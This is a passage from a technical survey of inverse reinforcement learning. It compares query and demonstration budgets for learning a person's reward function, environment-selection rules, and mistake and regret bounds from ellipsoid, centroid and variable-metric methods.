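The bonus method takes log₂(1/ε) queries, rounded up, for each of the d − 1 unknown rewards. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, that is 99 × 7 = 693 queries. The gamble method takes the 785 queries counted earlier, or 736 with the combined tournament. When ε is small, both totals are of order d log(1/ε).

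No learner can improve on that order, since the counting argument shows that any learner needs about (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) yes/no answers. Amin and colleagues use almost the same questions to prove their lower bound of Ω(d log(1/ε)) on the number of mistakes when someone else chooses the tasks. Each task in that proof concerns one state, and its bonus puts the threshold in the middle of the range the learner still considers possible, so the learner can do little better than guess.

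Sometimes far fewer queries are enough, because the learner doesn't need the whole reward function. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) use queries about whether the reward for one action in one state is at least some number b, which they note can be put to a person as a standard gamble. They tested their method on randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. On average, they needed fewer than 100 queries to find a provably optimal policy, while halving the range of every reward six times would have taken 300.

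Regan and Boutilier were looking for the best policy in one known environment, so their method concentrated on rewards that could change that policy. When it finished, the ranges of the 50 rewards still added up to 68% of their original total. Always halving the widest range brought this down to 16% but was slower to find a good policy. Their method is the better use of an expert's time if the environment will stay the same, but a learner that has to act elsewhere may need answers to many of the questions their method skipped.

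### Which assumption carries the speed

The two theorems depend on four main assumptions.

| Assumption | Its role | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can set any transitions | Each choice depends on one unknown reward | Answers overlap, and some rewards may stay ambiguous |
| The learner and the expert know the dynamics | The learner knows which threshold each choice tests | Estimates shift with the errors in the dynamics |
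| The expert is always optimal | The learner never has to repeat a question | One wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range |
| The expert shows a full policy | One demonstration answers a question in every state | Seven demonstrations become 693 queries |

Free choice of transitions makes every reward identifiable, but identifying it quickly depends on seeing the full policy. With only single answers, the number needed is again proportional to the number of states.

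This matters for a budget because providing a full policy takes some experts more work than others. If the expert is a computer program whose policy the learner can read off, seven demonstrations are seven units of work. A person would have to make a separate decision for each of 99 states in each demonstration, or 693 decisions in all. Watching the person act doesn't reduce that number in the bonus environment, because one run shows only whether the person stays in or leaves the state where the run began.

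Assuming that the expert is optimal is also demanding with so many answers. If each of the 693 answers independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, there would be about a one in a thousand chance that all were right, and about seven states would have at least one wrong answer. For the state worth 0.3, a wrong answer in the first round would confine the search to negative values, and the estimate would end up just below 0 even if every later answer were right. Mistakes are most likely in the last rounds, when the two options are nearly equal in value, but those mistakes affect the estimate less. If the expert is imperfect, questions therefore need to be repeated, and the number of repetitions depends on how the expert errs.

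Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic for a learner to shape an environment at will, and they think that in many settings a full policy is too much to ask for. Later work has relaxed both assumptions. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner see one run in each environment it chooses. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use single runs and prove a guarantee for a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. The number of runs in their guarantee grows with the number of reward parameters those environments can reveal.

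## When environments must be chosen from a fixed set

Few experimenters can build any environment they like. A robotics lab can change an object's weight or a table's friction, and a maze builder can move the walls, but neither can turn an action into a gamble between the best and worst states. The learner must then choose from a fixed list of environments. Trying them all would reveal as much about the reward function as the list allows, so the aim is to learn nearly as much from far fewer.

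Suppose the six-square grid has its walls back around square 2, so that the square is a dead end one step from the start, and the reward v there is between 0 and 1. The experimenter can lengthen the route to square 3 so that it takes from 1 to 12 steps more than the step onto square 2. With k extra steps the walk is worth 0.9^k, so this list of twelve environments tests twelve thresholds, from 0.9 down to 0.28. If v is 0.95, the person stays on square 2 in all of them, and the learner finds out only that v is above 0.9.

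### Removing as much volume as possible

Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for this setting. The learner tracks the volume of the feasible set, which is the length of the remaining range when only one reward is unknown. For each environment on the list, the learner calculates how much volume each possible answer from the expert would remove. It then picks the environment where the smallest of these amounts is largest.

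For a person with v = 0.6, the rule gives this sequence.

| Environment | Threshold | Person's choice | Remaining range for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 | Stay on square 2 | 0.478 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.729 | Walk to square 3 | 0.478 to 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.590 | Stay on square 2 | 0.590 to 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.656 | Walk to square 3 | 0.590 to 0.656 |

None of the other eight thresholds lies inside the last range, so these four environments give as much information as all twelve would. The rule is binary search restricted to the available thresholds.

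It works because information has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. An experiment removes every reward function that conflicts with its result, so it removes fewer if earlier experiments have already removed some of them. For example, the threshold 0.531 would have removed 0.531 of the range if the learner had tried it first, but only 0.053 after the threshold 0.478.

This leads to a guarantee. Suppose that the best possible strategy is certain to remove a volume OPT with n environments. If the greedy learner has removed less than that so far, those n environments would together close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes 1/n of it. The greedy learner picks an environment at least as good, and after B environments the gap is at most

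OPT · (1 − 1/n)^B ≤ OPT · e^(−B/n).

The learner needs B = n ln(OPT/τ) environments to bring the gap down to a tolerance τ. This is at most n ln(V/τ), where V is the starting volume. If five environments are enough for the best strategy and the tolerance is 1% of V, the greedy learner needs at most 24.

However, volume is a poor guide to accuracy when there are many unknown rewards. With 98 unknown rewards between 0 and 1, halving the range of only seven removes more than 99% of the volume but leaves the other 91 as uncertain as before. Knowing all 98 to within 0.01 requires shrinking the volume to about 50^(−98). At that tolerance, ln(V/τ) is 383, so the guarantee only limits the greedy learner to 383 times as many environments as the best strategy. Amin and Singh correctly describe their rule as optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but because the logarithm is of a volume, that factor grows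 in proportion to the number of unknown rewards.

In practice the rule did much better than that. Amin and Singh tested it on the 10-by-10 mazes described earlier, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. An exact search over all mazes was infeasible, so in each round the learner compared ten random mazes, using 1,000 reward functions sampled from the feasible set, and kept the best one. After seeing the expert's full policy in 25 mazes, it had an average error of 0.27 on the worst-estimated square. Learners that took random mazes had an error of at least 0.97, which the greedy learner reached after 16 mazes.

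An error of 0.97 is about the size of the reward on each of the five lesser squares, so the learners with random mazes could still have missed one of them completely. Their error had also stopped falling, and Amin and Singh suggest that by then the usual random mazes may have provided no new information.

### One environment with adjustable bonuses

In the bonus method of the previous section, the learner designed the environment so that each choice depended on one unknown reward. Amin and colleagues also study the case where the learner is given a single environment but can still set the bonus in each task.

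How well the reward can be identified depends on how much the available policies differ in occupancy. Value is the dot product of reward and occupancy, so the expert compares policies only by the differences between their occupancies. If every policy leads to the same occupancy, as when the states are sun and rain and nobody can change the weather, all policies are equally good whatever the bonus, and the expert's behaviour carries no information about the reward.

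Amin and colleagues measure the differences with a number they call the spread. They write the occupancies of the K available policies as the columns of a matrix, leaving out the reference state, and subtract the average column from each. The spread is the smallest singular value of the result, which measures how much the columns vary in the direction in which they vary least. With d unknown rewards, they prove that O(d² log(d/ε)) well-chosen bonuses can bring the largest error down to

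ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread.

For example, suppose the person starts in the reference state and can stay there, move to state A for good, or move to state B for good. The occupancies of A and B under these three policies are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The spread is 0.58, and the error is at most 1.7ε. Now suppose the third policy leads to B only one time in ten and to A otherwise, so its occupancy is (0.9, 0.1). The spread falls to 0.074 and the error bound rises to 13.5ε, because the person now has almost no way to show what they think of B.

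The learner can make up for this by dividing ε by eight, which adds few tasks because ε appears inside a logarithm. But the expert must then notice shortfalls one-eighth as large.

The number of policies K could also be a problem, since 20 states with two actions each already allow about a million policies. But the bound also holds for any subset of the columns, so a few very different policies can give a better bound than the full set.

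To prove the result, Amin and colleagues set the bonus to the negative of the learner's current estimate. All policies then look equally good to the learner, so any preference the expert has must come from an error in the estimate. If the error is too large, some policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, and a learner that proposes it gets a correction. The proof assumes that the learner always breaks the tie by proposing the worst policy. A real learner doesn't know which policy is worst, so the theorem shows that a short sequence of tasks exists but doesn't give a sure way to find it.

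### Choosing the environment with the largest expected loss

Volume counts every unknown reward equally, including those that make no difference to behaviour in any environment on the list. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose by expected loss instead. Their learner holds a belief about the reward, in the form of a probability for each candidate. For each environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under that belief. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has a large expected loss:

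max over environments of min over policies of E[loss].

In the twelve-threshold example, with all values of v equally likely, this rule also starts at 0.478. The two rules differ when the learner is unsure about a state that no sensible policy would visit. Reducing that uncertainty removes volume but doesn't change any policy's expected loss.

In a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava, the learner located all three goals after three rounds with two runs each. A learner that saw the same maze three times found only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others.

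Kleine Buening and colleagues also ran experiments on four simulated control problems. The learner saw 50 demonstrations and then had to act in ten new environments. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for expert behaviour.

| Problem | Environments chosen by expected loss | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
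| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and with the swimming robot. With the other two robots, random choice did slightly better, though the gaps are within the margin of error. For those two, most of the benefit came simply from seeing several environments.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the expected loss reaches zero in every environment on the list, the average reward under the learner's belief is optimal in all of them. They give no bound on how many demonstrations reaching zero loss takes.

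### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues give such a bound for a different selection rule. Their expert chooses randomly, following the exp(Q/λ) formula given earlier, and the learner knows λ. In each round, the learner picks an environment from the list and sees one or more of the expert's runs there. The reward is linear in d unknown parameters, and the goal is an estimate that works well even in the environment on the list where it does worst.

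The central quantity is curvature, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour reacts to a small change in the reward. The simplest case is a single choice between two options whose rewards differ by x. With λ = 1, the expert picks the better option with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A small change in x changes p at the rate p(1 − p), which is the curvature here. (The name comes from its other definition, as the second derivative of the expert's best value with respect to the reward.)

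| Difference in reward x | Probability of the better option | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

One choice at x = 0 gives the learner 14 times as much information about x as one choice at x = 4. Someone who almost always picks the same option reveals that they like it better, but not by how much. This is why binary search puts its thresholds in the middle of the remaining range.

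Curvature also determines how much the learner loses by acting on a wrong estimate. If its estimate of x is off by a small amount u, the loss is about ½ · curvature · u². This loss includes the expert's entropy bonus, so it also penalises choosing with the wrong probabilities. If an environment reveals little about some part of the reward, errors in that part therefore cause little loss there. The risk is that the learner collects its demonstrations in such environments and then has to act in one where the same errors cause large losses.

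With many parameters, curvature is a matrix, which gives a separate value for each direction in which the reward could change. In a given environment, the value is zero for changes that never affect behaviour, such as changes to the rewards of states that the expert can't reach. The remaining directions make up the environment's identifiable subspace. Pooling these subspaces across all environments on the list gives a larger one, of dimension d_U. As the rank test showed earlier, two environments are often enough to cover everything except a constant shift.

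### A warm-up, then the largest information gain

The learner's accumulated information is the sum of the curvatures of all the environments it has used. Villin and colleagues define an environment's information gain as the largest ratio, over all directions, of its curvature to the accumulated information. They prove that the learner's loss in any environment on the list is at most that environment's information gain times a factor that is the same for all environments. Their rule is to pick the environment with the largest gain, because the loss could be worst there and a demonstration there would help most.

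Suppose nine of ten environments reveal only how much a person likes A, and the tenth reveals only how much they like B. Each round adds one unit of information. Cycling through the list devotes nine rounds in ten to A, whereas the gain rule splits the rounds evenly between A and B.

| Method, after 100 rounds | Information about A | Information about B | Largest remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
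| Cycling through 10 environments | 90 | 10 | 1/10 |
| Gain rule with 10 environments | 50 | 50 | 1/50 |
| Cycling through 100 environments, 99 of them about A | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain rule with the same 100 environments | 50 | 50 | 1/50 |

Making the list ten times longer makes cycling ten times worse and leaves the gain rule where it was.

The table assumes that the learner knows the curvatures, but these depend on the true reward. A learner that thinks x is 4 when it is really 0 underestimates the information in that choice by a factor of 14, and might avoid the environment it most needs. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, in which the learner goes through the list in turn, without using its estimate at all. The warm-up ends when the learner has enough information in the direction it knows least about. The number of rounds this takes is at most

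(number of environments) × (information required / information gained in one pass through the list),

where the ratio refers to the least-known direction and is rounded up. This is where the length of the list matters. A hundred environments that all reveal the same thing make each pass a hundred rounds longer without speeding up the direction that is holding the learner back.

After the warm-up, the length of the list drops out. If the warm-up has used at most half of the budget and there are not too many runs per round, the loss in the worst environment on the list is, up to logarithmic factors, at most a constant times

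d⋆ · d_U / N,

where N is the total number of runs and d⋆ measures how noisy the runs are compared with the information they carry.

The reason is that the learner's accumulated information can't keep growing by a large factor each round. This information can be represented as an ellipsoid that is longer in directions the learner knows better. Picking an environment with gain g multiplies the ellipsoid's squared volume by at least 1 + g. But after n rounds, the squared volume can have grown only by a factor of about n^d_U, because the squared length of each of the d_U axes grows at most in proportion to n. The average gain over the n rounds is therefore at most about d_U log(n)/n. The learner always picks the environment with the largest gain, and gains never increase, so after n rounds no environment can have a gain much above this bound, however many are on the list.

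With N runs, the loss falls as 1/N even though errors in the reward parameters fall only as 1/√N, because the loss depends on the square of the error. For a perfectly optimal expert, the earlier bound on the loss was 2ε, which is proportional to the error itself. The faster rate is possible here because the expert's randomness removes the sharp thresholds at which a tiny error flips a decision.

The theorem's weak point is the length of its warm-up, because the information required grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a run. Villin and colleagues use runs of 100 steps, λ = 0.05 and one run per round in their experiments. With those values, the warm-up would take more than a billion runs, even if every run carried as much information as the theory allows. The experiments had a budget of 100 runs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that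 the required warm-up is conservative, and in practice set it to a third of the budget.

### Directions that no environment on the list reveals

A learner may also have to act in an environment that isn't on the list. Villin and colleagues extend their bound to this case by adding a bias term, which comes from the directions outside the identifiable subspace of the whole list. The first term still shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the bias does not shrink.

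In the example of the two cities, the learner never found out whether the person minds rain. Suppose it now has to plan a holiday for them, and the destination determines the weather. It can only guess whether to avoid rain, and more demonstrations in those cities would not improve the guess.

The bias is at most proportional to how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on the uncovered directions, multiplied by the square of the largest reward parameters the learner considers possible. Choosing better from the list changes neither factor, so the only remedy is to add a different environment to it.

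The learner can find the uncovered directions before it asks for any demonstrations, because the directions an environment can reveal depend only on its dynamics and on how the reward is parameterised, not on what the expert wants. Villin and colleagues calculate these directions from a policy that acts completely at random. Someone setting a query budget can therefore compare these directions with the environments where the learner will eventually act, and fix any gaps before paying an expert.

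### Results with 10 environments and with 100 mazes

In their first experiment, Villin and colleagues generated lists of ten environments, varying how much the environments on a list differed. Each environment had 20 states and five actions, and they gave every method 100 runs. When all ten environments provided the same information, the selection rule made no difference. When the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, the gain rule used them about equally often, much as cycling through the list would. The gain rule did better than the other methods on lists where some environments were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest. On those lists, it mostly chose the environments that had most in common with the rest of the list and the one least like the others.

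They then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest loss in any of them, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Gain rule from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then gain rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Largest expected loss | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
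| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly varied lists, using several environments cut the loss to about a sixth, and the choice of rule hardly mattered. On the uneven lists, cycling did no better than copying the expert's actions from a single environment, while the gain rule reduced the loss by about a third. Every method that used several environments still lost four to just over six times as much after an uneven list as after an even one. This fits the idea that a list's contents matter more than the order of selection, although the experiment doesn't separate the permanent bias from errors that more runs would have removed.

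The variant without a warm-up did best on both kinds of list. On the uneven lists, using a third of the budget for the warm-up raised the worst loss on the list itself by about 15%. Using half raised it by up to 30%, and cycling to the end roughly tripled it. A long warm-up therefore looks like a poor choice when the budget is small. Villin and colleagues suggest that the gain rule may not need a warm-up because it already starts with environments that reveal something new.

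The second experiment used 100 mazes of 49 squares, with three goals of unknown value. Without a warm-up, the gain rule needed 20 runs to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100. A single pass through the mazes takes all 100 runs, so cycling should do badly here. With a warm-up, the gain rule took about 60 runs to catch up with the version that had none. The gain rule also did better than cycling when the list had only five or 20 mazes.

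About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the learner often picked these. Kleine Buening and colleagues had designed their rule to avoid such mazes, because no policy can do much worse than the best one when every goal is out of reach. But an expert that chooses with some randomness will wander these mazes without favoring any direction, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. That helps a learner that has to estimate 245 unknown numbers, one for each action on each square. Such mazes would be less useful if the expert were a person, who might give up instead of wandering.

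The theorem doesn't explain these gains, even leaving the warm-up aside. Its bound for the gain rule contains d_U where the bound for cycling contains the number of environments, so it favours the gain rule only if the list is longer than d_U. Neither list was that long. The first experiment had 100 unknown parameters and a list of ten environments. By the earlier count for experts of this kind, a single environment with all 20 states in reach reveals about 80 of those parameters. In the second experiment, an open maze reveals nearly 200 parameters, and the list had 100 mazes. The evidence for the gain rule at these sizes therefore comes from the simulations, in which the expert followed exactly the model that the learner assumed.

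Sometimes the experimenter has to choose all the environments in advance. Villin and colleagues also tested a version that plans the whole sequence before the first demonstration, by calculating curvatures as if all rewards were zero. In the first experiment, it did nearly as well as the step-by-step version, and its best variant had a loss of 12.64 on the uneven lists. In the mazes, it did worse than cycling.

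### When a helpful teacher picks the examples

A teacher who knows the reward function can choose the most informative environments without having to search for them as the learner does. In the example with v = 0.6, the greedy learner tried four environments, but a teacher could get it to the same range by showing only the two with thresholds 0.590 and 0.656. If every threshold were available, two environments would be enough for a teacher to reach any desired accuracy, while a learner that halves the range each time would need one more environment for each doubling of accuracy.

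Larian and colleagues study this kind of teaching with several environments and several kinds of feedback. Each piece of feedback gives the learner one or more linear inequalities on the reward, and the teacher wants a small collection that supplies all the inequalities that matter. This is a version of set cover, the problem of covering a set of items with as few of the available subsets as possible. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so the teacher works greedily, first picking environments that add inequalities the others lack and then picking feedback within them that takes little effort to give. In simulations, learners taught this way lost less reward in new environments than learners who got the same amount of feedback spread uniformly.

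The best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most. With unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons narrowed it down most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A demonstration only compares the best behaviour with something else, but a teacher giving comparisons can also say which of two bad options is better, which may matter once the best option is no longer available.

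The teacher in this setting has to know the reward function in numerical form, and someone who could write it down would not need IRL. The size of the smallest teaching set is still useful as a lower bound on how many examples any learner needs to identify the same reward, because any sequence of questions that lets a learner identify the reward could also be used to teach it.

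## When tasks arrive in an order the learner does not choose

An assistant that books a person's travel can't choose which trips the person takes, and it has to act on each one while it is still learning what the person wants. Amin and colleagues call this setting repeated inverse reinforcement learning. The learner can't ask informative questions here, so there is no guarantee of when it will identify the reward. It can still be guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes, however long it works and whatever tasks arrive.

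### A demonstration after each mistake

The mistake counts given earlier come from a protocol in which the learner proposes a policy for each task. The person reveals the occupancy of the best policy for θ + R only if the proposed policy falls short of that best policy by more than a tolerance ε. Here R is the known task reward and θ is the person's own reward, which stays the same whether the task is fetching coffee or driving to work. An opponent who has studied the learner's past behaviour may choose the tasks.

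The person has to inspect every proposal, but only needs to say whether its shortfall is above ε, not how large it is. Amin and colleagues consider this a fair demand, since a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake.

Because value is the dot product of reward and occupancy, a task is a list of vectors, one for each policy. The learner must pick the vector x that maximizes (θ + R) · x. The list can be enormous, but the theorem depends only on d, the number of unknown rewards. This is one fewer than the number of states because the reference state's reward is fixed at 0.

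If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as cost, travel time and number of changes, d is the number of features, and the number of states no longer matters. To fit features into the theorem, Amin and colleagues divide each policy's feature totals by d, which also divides every shortfall by d. With ten features, a tolerance of 0.1 on the original scale therefore becomes 0.01 in the theorem.

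### Each mistake shrinks an ellipsoid

The learner starts from the assumption that every component of θ lies between −1 and 1. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the candidate rewards still in play, and acts as if the centre c of the ellipsoid were the true reward. Suppose that it proposes x and the person corrects it to x*. Then two things are known:

(θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε, because the person called it a mistake, and

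(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0, because x looked at least as good to the learner.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the task reward and leaves

(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

The true reward therefore lies on a known side of a hyperplane through the ellipsoid's centre. The learner discards the half on the other side and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

With two unknown rewards, for states A and B, the starting ellipsoid is a disc of radius √2 around (0, 0). Suppose the first task is to choose between going to A or B. The learner is indifferent and proposes B, and the person corrects it to A. The learner keeps the half of the disc where A is worth at least as much as B and encloses it in a new ellipse centred at (0.33, −0.33). The new ellipse has 77% of the original area rather than 50%, because it also includes some rewards that the correction ruled out.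 In d dimensions, each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), so in ten dimensions the bound guarantees only a 4.4% reduction per cut.

The volume also has a floor. Any candidate θ′ that a cut discards satisfies (θ − θ′) · (x* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x sum to at most 1, and so do those of x*, so θ and θ′ must differ by more than ε/2 in at least one component. Candidates closer to the truth than that always survive, and among them is at least a ball of radius ε/4. The ellipsoid begins as a ball of radius √d, so its volume can fall by a factor of (4√d/ε)^d at most. The number of mistakes M then satisfies

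M ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε),

which is O(d² log(d/ε)).

For d = 10 unknowns and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, 4√d/ε is about 126. The logarithm of the total shrinkage is at most 10 × ln 126 = 48.4, and each mistake adds at least 1/22 to that logarithm, so the learner can make at most about 1,065 mistakes. If the unknowns were feature weights and the tolerance had to be rescaled to 0.01, the limit would be about 1,571.

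One factor of d in the bound comes from having d numbers to identify. The other comes from the new ellipsoid bulging past the region left after each cut, which restores a larger share of the removed volume as the dimension increases.

### A sequence of tasks that forces mistakes

The lower bound of Ω(d log(1/ε)) comes from an opponent who uses the binary search of the bonus method to force mistakes. In the proof by Amin and colleagues, the opponent draws each component of θ at random between −1 and 1, then works in phases, going through the d states in turn in each phase. Every task offers a choice between the reference state and one other state. The opponent adds a bonus to that other state so that the range of values still possible for its total reward is centred on zero. The learner has to guess each answer before seeing it, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

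A wrong choice counts only while the gap between the options can exceed ε, so the opponent has about log₂(1/ε) phases and can force up to d/2 expected mistakes in each. This gives the bound, which also holds for learners that randomise. The constants are modest, so with d = 10 and ε = 0.1 the proof guarantees only five mistakes on average.

Five and 1,065 are a long way apart, and most of the gap turns out to be the ellipsoid's fault.

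### Cutting through the centroid

One method in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the centroid, or centre of mass, of the region of remaining candidates. It relies on Grünbaum's theorem that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region, in any dimension, leaves at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume on each side.

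Suppose that the learner in the repeated protocol keeps the exact region instead of an ellipsoid around it, and acts on the region's centroid. The two inequalities above still hold with the centroid as c, so each mistake still produces a cut through c, and now the cut removes at least 37% of the volume. The region begins as a cube with sides of length 2. By the argument about discarded candidates, it always contains a cube with sides of length ε/2, even if θ sits in a corner. So

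(ε/2)^d ≤ 2^d · (1 − 1/e)^M,

and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ 2.2 · d · ln(4/ε).

The new limit no longer includes the squared dimension, and it has the same order as the lower bound. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit falls from 1,065 mistakes to 80. For the 100-square grid at a tolerance of 0.01, it falls from about 164,000 to about 1,300.

Tracking the exact region takes more computation than tracking an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid takes about d² numbers to describe, however many mistakes there have been, while the exact region gains a face with every mistake, and its centroid usually has to be estimated by random sampling. An estimate is good enough, because Gollapudi and colleagues use a version of the theorem that allows cuts to miss the centroid slightly. If the miss is at most 1/(20(d + 1)) of the region's width in the direction of the cut, at least 26% of the volume still lies on each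 side. When a person supplies the corrections, extra computing time is almost certainly better than a thousand extra mistakes.

### Corrections that are single runs

Amin and colleagues explain that the protocol must be adapted carefully when the expert shows single runs. A single run by the learner may go well or badly by luck, so the expert can't judge the policy from it. Instead, the expert checks each action and counts an error when an action is worse than the best one in that state by more than ε.

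The person starts the correction in the state where the learner made the error. If they restarted the task from the beginning, they might never reach that state, and their run would then give no information about the error. Their run could also earn less reward than the learner's, since errors come to light only on some runs. A bad action in the state where the correction starts means that the learner's policy is bad from that state onwards, and the inequalities still apply.

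One run is still a noisy sample, and a cut based on it might discard the true reward. The learner therefore averages a batch of corrections before making each cut. A batch needs on the order of 1/ε² corrections, which accounts for the extra factor in the trajectory bound. The learner doesn't improve while it collects a batch, so the person may correct the same error many times. Centroid cuts would reduce d² to d here as well, but they wouldn't make the batches smaller.

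### Few mistakes without identification

A learner that gets the same task every day soon stops making mistakes and stops learning about the reward. If the travel assistant always books the same commute, its clean record reflects easy tasks rather than a good understanding of the reward. The mistake bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes over its lifetime, but not when it makes them. An assistant with a bound of 80 that has made one mistake in three years could still make 79 more, many of them in a single unusual week.

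Amin and colleagues give a condition under which a learner that stops making mistakes has identified the reward function. If, from some round onwards, no possible task could make the learner err again, however ties are broken, then every component of its estimate is within ε of the truth.

The proof again uses a bonus that cancels the learner's estimate to create a tie. If the learner thinks a state is worth 0.2 but it is worth 0.6, a bonus of −0.2 makes it look equal to the reference state, although the person would gain 0.4 by going there. Choosing the reference state is then a mistake at any tolerance below 0.4. So if no task can lead the learner to make a mistake at tolerance ε, none of its estimates is off by more than ε.

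The condition covers all possible tasks, including those that never arrive, so nobody can check it from the learner's record. Nor can the learner make it hold as long as someone else sets the tasks. This affects the person's workload as well as safety, because they can stop inspecting every proposal only once the reward function is identified.

### Adding up shortfalls instead of counting mistakes

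Other researchers study nearly the same problem under different names. Gollapudi and colleagues call it contextual recommendation and give the example of a navigation service. The service recommends a route without knowing how the driver weighs features such as travel time, traffic and number of turns, and then sees which route the driver takes. In operations research the problem is called online inverse linear optimisation. In both versions, the hidden weights w* and the options are vectors of length at most 1.

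The score is regret, the sum of the learner's shortfalls over T rounds:

regret = Σ w* · (expert's choice − learner's recommendation).

A learner that falls short by 0.09 in each of 10,000 rounds makes no mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1, but its regret is 900. Finite regret also doesn't imply a finite number of imperfect recommendations. Shortfalls of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64, although the learner is never exactly right. Finite regret does limit the number of mistakes at any fixed tolerance ε to the regret divided by ε.

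The feedback also differs. The navigation service observes the driver's choice in every round, without any extra effort from the driver, but receives no signal about whether its own suggestion was nearly as good. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) point out in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* that the 2017 protocol supplies this as an additional yes/no signal.

That signal ensures that every cut comes from a shortfall above ε, so candidates near the truth always survive. Without it, a cut can pass extremely close to w*, and the region can become a long sliver with almost no volume, inside which the learner may still be far from the truth. Besbes and colleagues show that if the learner acts on a central candidate, the axis of the narrowest cone around the remaining candidates, an opponent can make it lose a substantial amount in every round while it learns almost nothing. They fix this by replacing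 the region with a cone that has an elliptical cross-section and skipping updates that would make the cone too thin, which gives regret of order d⁴ log T.

Gollapudi and colleagues bound the total shortfall at order d log T by padding the region. Their learner adds a margin of 1/T on all sides and acts on the centroid of the padded region. Whenever the original region is wider than about 43d/T in the direction of a cut, the cut removes at least 10% of the padded volume. The padded volume never falls below that of a ball of radius 1/T, so this can happen in only about 9.5 · d · ln(T + 1) rounds. In each of the other rounds the shortfall is at most a constant times d/T, and since there are at most T of them, together they add at most a constant times d.

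### From d log T to the square root of d

These bounds still grow with T, so a learner's regret could grow without limit as it works longer. Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on T, but it is exponential in d log d. No one knew whether such a bound could be polynomial in d until August 2026, when Dewasurendra proved a bound of order d for a learner that takes a weighted vote over many candidate rewards. Two better results followed in September and another in October.

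| Date | Method | Regret, up to a constant | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, gradient descent | √T | d |
| 2021 | Besbes and colleagues, cones | d⁴ log T | Polynomial in d and T |
| 2021 | Gollapudi and colleagues, padded centroid | d log T | Polynomial in d and T |
| 2021 | Gollapudi and colleagues, inscribed ellipsoid | e^(O(d log d)) | Polynomial in d and T |
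| 2025 | Online Newton step | d log T | d² and a projection |
| March 2026 | Second-order perceptron | d log T | d² |
| August 2026 | Dewasurendra, weighted vote | d | T to a power of order d |
| September 2026 | Variable metric | d | d² |
| September 2026 | Matrix weights | √d | dT to a power of order d |
| October 2026 | Revocable metric | √d | d² log T on average |

Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) introduced the online Newton step to this problem in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*. They estimate that the padded centroid takes time of order d⁵T³ or more per round, whereas the time per round of their method doesn't grow with T. Sakaue's later perceptron method doesn't need the projection step.

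Some researchers obtained finite regret earlier, or with simpler methods, by restricting the options. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya assume that an option's shortfall is at least proportional to its distance from the best option. Oki and Sakaue require the set of options to have a special combinatorial structure, and Kitaoka requires whole-number options of bounded size. Kitaoka also bounds the number of imperfect recommendations, which can be unlimited even when regret is finite.

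The variable-metric method comes from Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*. Their learner keeps a current estimate p of the true weights w*, rather than a region. When the expert's choice differs from the recommendation, the difference between the two gives a direction v along which w* lies at least as far as p. The learner moves its estimate in that direction. It also keeps a matrix, the metric, that records how much it has already corrected the estimate in each direction, and it takes shorter steps in directions it has corrected more.

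The proof bounds the regret by roughly 1/α + αS, where α is the basic step size and S is the sum of the squared step lengths measured in the metric, so the bound depends on how fast the steps shrink. In one dimension, the usual way of updating the metric makes the squared lengths fall like 1/t, and over a million rounds the sum of 1/t is 14.4 and still rising. Cai and colleagues strengthen the metric more when steps are already short, so that the squared lengths fall like 1/t². The sum of 1/t² never exceeds 1.65, so log T drops out of the bound.

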